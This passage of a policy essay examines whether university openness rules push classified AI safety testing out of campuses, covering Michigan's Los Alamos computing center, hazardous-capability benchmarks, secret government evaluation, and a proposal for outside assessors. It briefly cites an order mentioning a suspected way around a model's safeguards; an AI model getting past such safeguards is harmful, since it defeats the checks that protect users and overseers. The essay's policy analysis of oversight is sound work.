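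The University of Michigan responds that Los Alamos brings expertise as well as computers. The two institutions have published nearly 2,000 papers together, and Los Alamos manages $40 million in research contracts with Michigan. In the university's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility* (2026), Ceccio said that Los Alamos had compared offers from several universities and states before choosing Michigan. Los Alamos would also open a satellite campus in Ann Arbor, and the project would create 200 permanent jobs. The university's *U-M evaluating sites for high-performance computing facility to advance public research* adds that the center could attract companies that work with classified information.

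The center could in principle help with AI safety, because it would have secure computers and probably some of the cleared experts needed to test AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. But the university does not mention such tests in its published answers, and Michigan's own researchers would not automatically be able to take part in them.

The university chose a site away from campus because the campus lacked adequate access to high-voltage power lines, and the choice had little to do with openness. Asked why the university did not build the center on campus, Ceccio replied, "We'd love to. We actually tried to do that." The university then spent more than a year comparing sites and rejected Willow Run itself because of contaminated land and complicated property rights. With a better power supply, Michigan might have put a large classified facility in Ann Arbor.

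### Opposition and approval

Many residents of Ypsilanti Township oppose the center, mostly for local reasons. They worry about noise and about how much electricity and water it will use. At full size, it could use 650,000 gallons of water a day. The University of Michigan is a state university, so it does not have to follow the township's zoning rules or pay property tax. In April 2026, the local water authority voted to refuse new service to data centers for a year. In June, Democrats in the state legislature introduced a bill to limit the university's power to buy land without local approval.

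Secrecy has made the dispute worse. In June, Dingell (2026) wrote to the university and Los Alamos of her "deep frustration with the lack of transparency". When the university confirmed the site in August, local officials complained that far too many details were secret (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*). Much of what residents wanted to know, such as how the center would be cooled, had nothing to do with nuclear secrets. The university said it could not answer some of these questions until it had chosen a site.

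Others object to the weapons research itself. An organizer from the graduate students' union told Epperson that the center should not be built anywhere. Gault (2026) reports in *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* that supporters include members of an electricians' union, one of whom told the Regents that the center would create more than 300 construction jobs.

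On November 19, 2026, the Regents voted 7 to 1 to go ahead, approving up to $785 million in construction costs. The university promised $5 million over five years for community projects in the area. Paul Brown, the only Regent to vote no, had said in August that the university had not properly consulted the people most affected. *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026) reported that the township responded that it would sue. Its officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project, according to Allnutt (2026) in *‘We don't want your community benefits’*.

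The project was still moving forward on December 5, when *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research* (Harb, 2026) put the cost of its first phase at $450 million. The first building would cover 125,000 square feet, and the center could grow to 300,000. Environmental studies are expected to continue until March 2027, and construction to begin late that year. The university expects the center to open in 2030, while Giella gives 2031. Los Alamos could still decide not to pay for its part, which may threaten the project more than the lawsuit does.

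### What separation protects

Separating secret research from open research works best for protecting teaching. MIT's foreign students do not have to walk past locked laboratories on the main campus, and no student there needs a clearance to finish a degree. Reviews of papers and theses weaken this protection somewhat, but MIT students who want to avoid secret research can still do so easily. Michigan's students could probably avoid it too, since the open half of the center would be for research that they can publish.

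Moving secret research a few miles away does much less for science, because other researchers cannot check a classified result from Lincoln Laboratory any more easily than one from a locked room on campus. Professors with clearances who review work at Lincoln may catch some mistakes, so close ties between the campus and the laboratory can improve the secret research, but they also bring more restrictions back to campus.

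A sponsor can also easily influence a campus from a distance, because its influence depends on money and people. *Sparking collaboration* (Gibson, 2025), a Los Alamos publication, describes the Michigan center as a place for "joint research in science, energy, and national security". The two institutions already share some staff through joint appointments. Fitch has described a "loop" in which national security money helps basic science and the results help nuclear weapons. Rohde fears that Michigan's computer scientists will come to depend on Los Alamos and choose their questions accordingly. Her fear is a prediction, but the center's planners want much of the exchange that worries her.

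Responsibility depends on how much control the university keeps. MIT had enough authority over its Instrumentation Laboratory to forbid new missile work, though it soon gave the laboratory up. Michigan would provide the land, the building and much of the money for research that it could neither see nor direct. It could reduce this problem by writing a right of review into the lease and getting clearances for a few officials or professors, as it did for Willow Run. The cleared reviewers could not tell the public everything they saw, but they could warn the Regents if Los Alamos used the center for something the university had not agreed to.

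## Whether the rules push AI safety work out of universities

When MIT does a secret project at Lincoln Laboratory, it has decided where the work should go. An openness rule could also have an effect that nobody decided on. AI safety research that a university would have done well might go to a company or an agency, or never happen, because the rule forbids it. The argument that this happens has four premises:

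1. Some valuable AI safety work has to be secret.
2. Openness rules forbid this work on campus.
3. The university has no adequate outlet for it elsewhere.
4. Without the rule, the university would do the work.

If all four premises are true, the rules push valuable safety work out of universities. The argument depends most on the last one, because a rule cannot push out work that the university would never have taken on.

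### How much of the work has to be secret

The law requires secrecy for tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. Tests in biology seem to need less secrecy, since the researchers who ran the 2025 trial with beginners could publish their methods.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should not publish anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack with AI. But he thinks narrow restrictions could achieve this and sees no reason to hide the criteria for judging models or the definition of a covered model.

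Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simpler measure, such as computing power, so developers would know whether the government will review their model. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures of this kind, including processor speed.

The first premise is therefore true of only a fairly small part of the field. That part can still matter a great deal if one of its tests would reveal that a model can help someone build a weapon.

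### What the rules forbid and where else it can go

As the five imagined projects showed, the second premise is true of classified work but mostly false of work involving a company's secrets, because a university can usually negotiate acceptable terms.

Whether a professor has an adequate place to do classified research depends on her university. At MIT, she can go to Lincoln Laboratory or Draper. George Washington University provides no security clearances, so a professor there has to find another organization that will provide one. Students at every university are worse off than professors, because they usually cannot use classified work for a degree.

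Professors can also judge some sensitive results without going through the government. Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent association of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies. The group appeared in public on November 29, 2026, amid speculation that an AI system had made a disruptive discovery about encryption. A day later it published its first assessment, concluding that new research from Anthropic posed no immediate threat to the encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

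That is much faster than getting a security clearance. But Anthropic had released the research, and a group like this can do little about a result that a company or an agency does not release. The third premise is mostly false for professors at MIT, closer to true for professors with no cleared laboratory nearby, and true for most students.

### Would universities do the work without the rules?

No study seems to have measured displacement directly. A good study would follow similar universities before and after a rule change, or count the secret projects that professors turned down and find out who did them instead.

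Official statistics do little to show whether the rules push work out of universities. The National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2025* covers how much universities spend on research, who pays, and whether the money comes through grants or contracts, but it does not separate classified research from open research. It also excludes federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and any work professors do at outside institutions that is not in the university's accounts. If a classified project moved from MIT's campus to Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, it would drop out of MIT's figures.

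University associations, including COGR, surveyed their members in 2007 about limits on publication and on foreign researchers in federal awards. Such a survey can measure how often sponsors ask for restrictions, but not where the work goes when a university refuses. Even Rick Hale, an engineering professor at the University of Kansas who thought its policies too restrictive, said the financial effect of changing them was difficult to gauge, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Task force working to develop new classified research policy*.

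The most useful counts come from a University of Maryland review in 2016 and 2017, when the university was considering relaxing its own policy. The university asked the other members of the Big Ten, a group of 14 large research universities, about restricted research. The term covered any project with limits on publication or on participants' citizenship, so most of these projects were probably not classified.

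| University | Policy at the time | Restricted research it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Allowed, including classified work | About 24 active national security projects over two or three years, and about ten requests a month involving company secrets |
| Michigan | Allowed, except classified work | 24 requests for publication limits in five years, all approved |
| Purdue | Allowed, at times including classified work | A small part of its funded research |
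| Rutgers | Allowed | Very few projects |
| Indiana | Possible after a committee review | No requests so far |
| Minnesota | Only in extremely rare cases | One exception since January 2013 |

Illinois did far more restricted research than Minnesota, which fits the displacement argument. But allowing restricted research is evidently not enough to make it common. Nobody at Indiana had used the university's procedure for approving restrictions, and Rutgers allowed restricted research but had little of it.

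The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, because a university whose engineers already want defense contracts is more likely to adopt a permissive policy. The counts are also ten years old and cover every field, so they don't measure AI research specifically.

The historical evidence gives some support to both sides. After the Second World War, the armed services were the main sponsors of MIT's on-campus electronics laboratory. According to the 2002 report by Chan and colleagues, the laboratory's research was mostly unclassified at first, but it took on more classified work until MIT moved that work to Lincoln. When Michigan relaxed its rules in 1987, almost no classified work followed. MIT in the 1950s had professors who had done secret research during the war and a sponsor with plenty of money. A permissive rule may change very little without willing sponsors and professors.

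Permissive rules also have limits. Florida State University allows classified research, but only at the Confidential and Secret levels and only in a university unit with its own clearance. The government ran its nuclear-related tests of Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment, so Florida State's policy would not have allowed them either.

### Where the hazardous testing happens on campus

Nobody has counted how many evaluations of hazardous AI capabilities each university does, but public examples don't suggest that universities that allow classified research do more of them. Stanford, whose openness rule is among the strictest, produced Cybench in 2024, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks that companies have used to test their models. Researchers at Berkeley, which also refuses classified research on campus, produced CyberGym in 2025, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce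 known flaws in real software. At Illinois, which allows classified work, researchers showed in 2024 that a model could exploit recently published software flaws, and they worked openly, as the Stanford and Berkeley groups did.

AI safety research also takes place at universities that restrict classified work. In 2025 about 600 people worked full time at organizations that focus on technical AI safety, and roughly a fifth of them were in university groups. Some of the larger American groups were at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Wisconsin, none of which normally accepts classified research on campus. These numbers are rough, and they leave out many professors who work on safety but don't belong to a safety group.

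This is good evidence that openness rules have not stopped universities from testing dangerous capabilities. But a classified evaluation at Purdue or Illinois might never become public, so the evidence is weak on how much secret testing the permissive universities do.

### Better explanations

Companies also lead in published safety research, which openness rules do not restrict. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from 2020 to March 2025 by five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The companies' papers had far more citations on average, and the companies' lead in total citations was even larger for safety and reliability research.

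Citations measure influence, not the amount or quality of research, and a paper about a famous model will attract attention whoever writes it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also points out that paper counts miss the research companies don't publish, sometimes because it would help competitors. Companies' share of the research is therefore probably larger than their share of the papers. Still, companies have some advantage even where no rule restricts universities, and they presumably have it in secret work too.

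**Access to models.** Companies decide who can test a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators usually get days with a model instead of weeks. Often they can only send it questions and read its answers, and cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

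Neither organization has an openness rule, and both specialize in this work. A university that dropped its rule would be unlikely to get better terms than they did. Waiting for the public version is a poor substitute, because its safety filters can hide what the model can do. Lack of access probably best explains why universities do so little testing of unreleased models.

Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways for companies to give outsiders more access without losing control of their secrets, including temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, and software that lets a researcher analyze a model without obtaining a copy. These measures would help most university researchers more than changing the rules on classified work would.

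A shortage of computing power explains less of why AI safety work leaves universities. A professor can usually test a company's model by sending questions to the company's own machines, so her university needs little hardware. Computing power matters more if she wants to train a large model, study how one works internally, or run classified tests.

AI companies pay far more than universities do. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way will be the scarcest resource for any system of oversight, and says this expertise has increasingly moved to the private sector. Few of these people can have left universities because of a ban on classified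 research, since most had never wanted to do any.

A professor who applied for a security clearance to test a particular model would probably not receive it until several newer models had been released. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), O'Brien warns that hiring and clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy". He recommends clearing a reserve of experts in advance so that the government can call on them in an emergency, which would suit professors well.

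**Foreign students.** A classified project excludes most foreign students, whatever the university's policy. Milder limits on foreign researchers can also decide whether a laboratory takes a contract. Wisconsin told the University of Maryland that if a sponsor barred foreign researchers, it would ask whether the professor planned to use any. Wisconsin would probably accept the award if she did not, but would reject it if she did and the sponsor would not drop the condition. Many computer science professors could not staff a project without foreign students.

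The government can also impose such limits without a research contract. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. An openness rule could not have kept those models available to a foreign doctoral student.

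Some universities can find secure space cheaply. A company in Illinois's research park, for example, had a secure room ready to use. But Michigan told Maryland that secure facilities for restricted projects take a lot of time and money, so it preferred to build them only after winning an award. A university with one or two classified projects would have trouble justifying the expense.

If Stanford abolished its rule, a professor who wanted to write questions for the classified benchmark would still have to meet all the government's requirements for classified work. The rule is probably not what stops most professors from doing this work.

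One reply is that the rules helped create the other barriers. Stanford once had the buildings and security-cleared staff for secret research, and after its ban it had no reason to keep them. Comparing universities today may therefore understate the rules' effect over more than 50 years. But the rules do not explain why universities also struggle to get access to unreleased models or keep their best researchers, and those problems affect much more of AI safety than classification does.

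The last premise is therefore probably true of a few classified projects at universities with strong military ties, but false of most sensitive AI safety work.

### Who does the sensitive work now

Four kinds of organization do most of the known testing:

- **AI companies** test their own models first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it limited the model's release.
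- **Government testers** examine some models before the public can use them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **National laboratories** have scientists with clearances and laboratories for dangerous materials. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint study of how well AI models could help people with biology tasks in a real laboratory.
- **Nonprofit evaluators** run tests that companies and charities pay for. Active Site's biology trial is the best-documented example.

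The national laboratories do a lot of AI work that has little to do with testing AI's safety. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research, and that Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control.

University researchers take part in this system mostly as individuals. Professors advise agencies and join outside groups, and one of Charnock's coauthors works at MIT. Universities also take part through the laboratories they manage, such as Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

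### Does keeping the work off campus contain dangerous knowledge?

The case for leaving this work to companies and agencies is that fewer people learn dangerous things. Universities are easy to steal from because they have many visitors, shared computers and people who come and go every year. CSIS warns that each new partner in a research network gives hackers another way in, and that hackers look for the organization with the weakest security. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies can accidentally carry one company's secrets to another.

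This is a good reason not to give every interested department the answers to a test of nuclear weapons knowledge. But openness rules sort research by whether someone requires secrecy, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the research is. Stanford's rule excludes a classified project even if the secret part is a routine measurement, yet it doesn't exclude open research with obvious hazards. For example, Stanford researchers have used AI to help design viruses that attack bacteria. This work could lead to new treatments, but it also raises questions about what else people might design.

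The organizations that hold the secrets are not perfectly secure either. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reported intrusions into its internal systems by people looking for details of its models. Moving the work off campus probably reduces the risk of leaks, but how much depends on the security of the organization that takes it on.

### What universities could have added

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company's own staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce both false alarms and false negatives, in which evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which AI companies founded, distinguishes assessors who check how a company did its own tests from those who test the model by other methods. Professors could do both, and most have less at stake in the results than a company does, although some take money from the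 companies.

Universities may also be good places to start a new field. Chan and colleagues studied the history of Lincoln Laboratory and other organizations that grew out of MIT, interviewed Lincoln's staff, and concluded that setting up such laboratories at universities benefits the country considerably. They attributed this mainly to the people and equipment that universities can attract. This argument applies fairly well to hazardous-capability evaluation, which is a young field with few agreed methods. This argument supports a laboratory like Lincoln at least as much as it supports secret work on campus.

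The loss to students is harder to measure. For its review, the University of Maryland collected answers from two graduate students at Michigan who had worked on jet engine materials under General Electric's restrictions. Both were glad they had done the work. One, who by then worked with one of the company's competitors, said it had been better for making contacts than anything their colleagues experienced. General Electric needed at least eight weeks to review a thesis before anyone outside the student's committee could read it.

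But the same student said others on the team, who studied how the material failed, had a much harder time. The other student said some earlier members of the project had not known they would have trouble publishing. A student who tests AI models for dangerous abilities would be in much the same position as the students who studied failures, because the most important results would also be the ones the sponsor most wanted to hold back.

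Most of this training does not require classified information. A student can learn to design a good hacking test on public software and public models, and an agency can get her a clearance after it hires her. She misses out on working with classified information, and perhaps on the contacts that would lead to such a job.

### Criticism of secret testing

Critics of the government's new testing system agree across political lines that secrecy also limits what the public knows about AI. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the technology industry, said that people outside the process "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". They also can't see who is helping to shape the framework. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, were to learn the details.

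Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from the libertarian side. He argues that the point of an evaluation is to give people a second opinion on a company's claims, and that a secret evaluation cannot do this because outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent. People may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or that the government held back a model for political reasons. He thinks a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

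That last step goes too far, because a secret test can still find a dangerous flaw and lead the company to fix it before release. But Londoño is right that such a test does little to justify public confidence.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them. A university group that releases its own models, like other open-source developers, might not know whether the government considered its model dangerous.

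The government has good reasons for some of this secrecy. Developers might train their models on published test questions, and a test may draw on intelligence about foreign hackers. Companies are also more willing to share an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect its details. In its June order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a suspected way around the model's safeguards.

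These reasons apply to test questions, detailed results and companies' designs, but they are much weaker for the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. The administration still has not released most of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement in September with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

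The European Union has shown that a government can test models under public rules. RUSI notes that a published law lets the EU's AI Office request access to general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. Those experts could come from universities. The EU can keep the details of a particular test confidential, but anyone can read in the law who may order one and on what grounds.

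Secrecy could also make the tests worse. Chan and colleagues' warning that classified programs can degrade without outside review also applies to AI benchmarks, which may degrade faster than most programs. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models soon reach the top score on many tests, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate means little once the developer changes the model.

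In Rosen and O'Brien's report, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, makes a related criticism of the executive order. He says the benchmarking process is entirely internal to the government, with no apparent role for independent evaluators. He doubts that government staff alone can keep up with the number of new models, and recommends standards that would give qualified outsiders access.

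### A plan for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to bring in outside reviewers without making the benchmark public. The proposal is a response to the NSA's role in both writing the test and, through the agency's director, deciding which models have reached the threshold. If the test is wrong, nobody outside could notice, and the government could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

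The proposal would have the Pentagon assign the testing to FFRDCs. It names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All of them have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmark.
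2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to one of the centers. The developer gives the center access under confidentiality terms.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps full records.
4. It sends the government a classified report, which says for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or whether the result is undetermined.
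5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The government already divides the work this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors test whether a service is secure, and officials then decide whether to accept the risk. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, or starting with a one-year pilot. These figures are starting points, not firm estimates.

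The centers would be fairly independent of AI companies, because their contracts restrict outside work and their money comes from the government. They would be much less independent of the agencies whose judgment they were checking. All four have sponsors among the agencies that carry out the order, and a center's staff might worry that disagreeing often with the NSA would put their next assignment at risk.

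Another problem with the plan is that the centers would measure models against a benchmark the agencies had already written, without first checking the benchmark. If it tested the wrong abilities, a center could apply it perfectly and still miss the danger. The outside scrutiny that Chan and colleagues had in mind would therefore have to cover the benchmark too. Professors with clearances could review it every few months at Lincoln, where some of them already work, and publish a short unclassified statement on whether it was still a good test.

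The public would learn little else from the proposal, because the centers' reports would be classified. Its second recommendation would help more, by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners after taking public comments. The government has had trouble without such criteria before. A federal cybersecurity partnership set up in 2021 drew its first members largely from the biggest technology companies, and the responsible agency's advisers later told it to clarify the requirements for joining. With published criteria, a university could at least find out whether it qualified for early access and what it would have to keep secret in return.

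MIT and Carnegie Mellon could take part in the testing without changing their campus rules, since the work would happen at laboratories that already do classified research. Most other universities have no such laboratory, so their professors would have to join as consultants or visiting staff.
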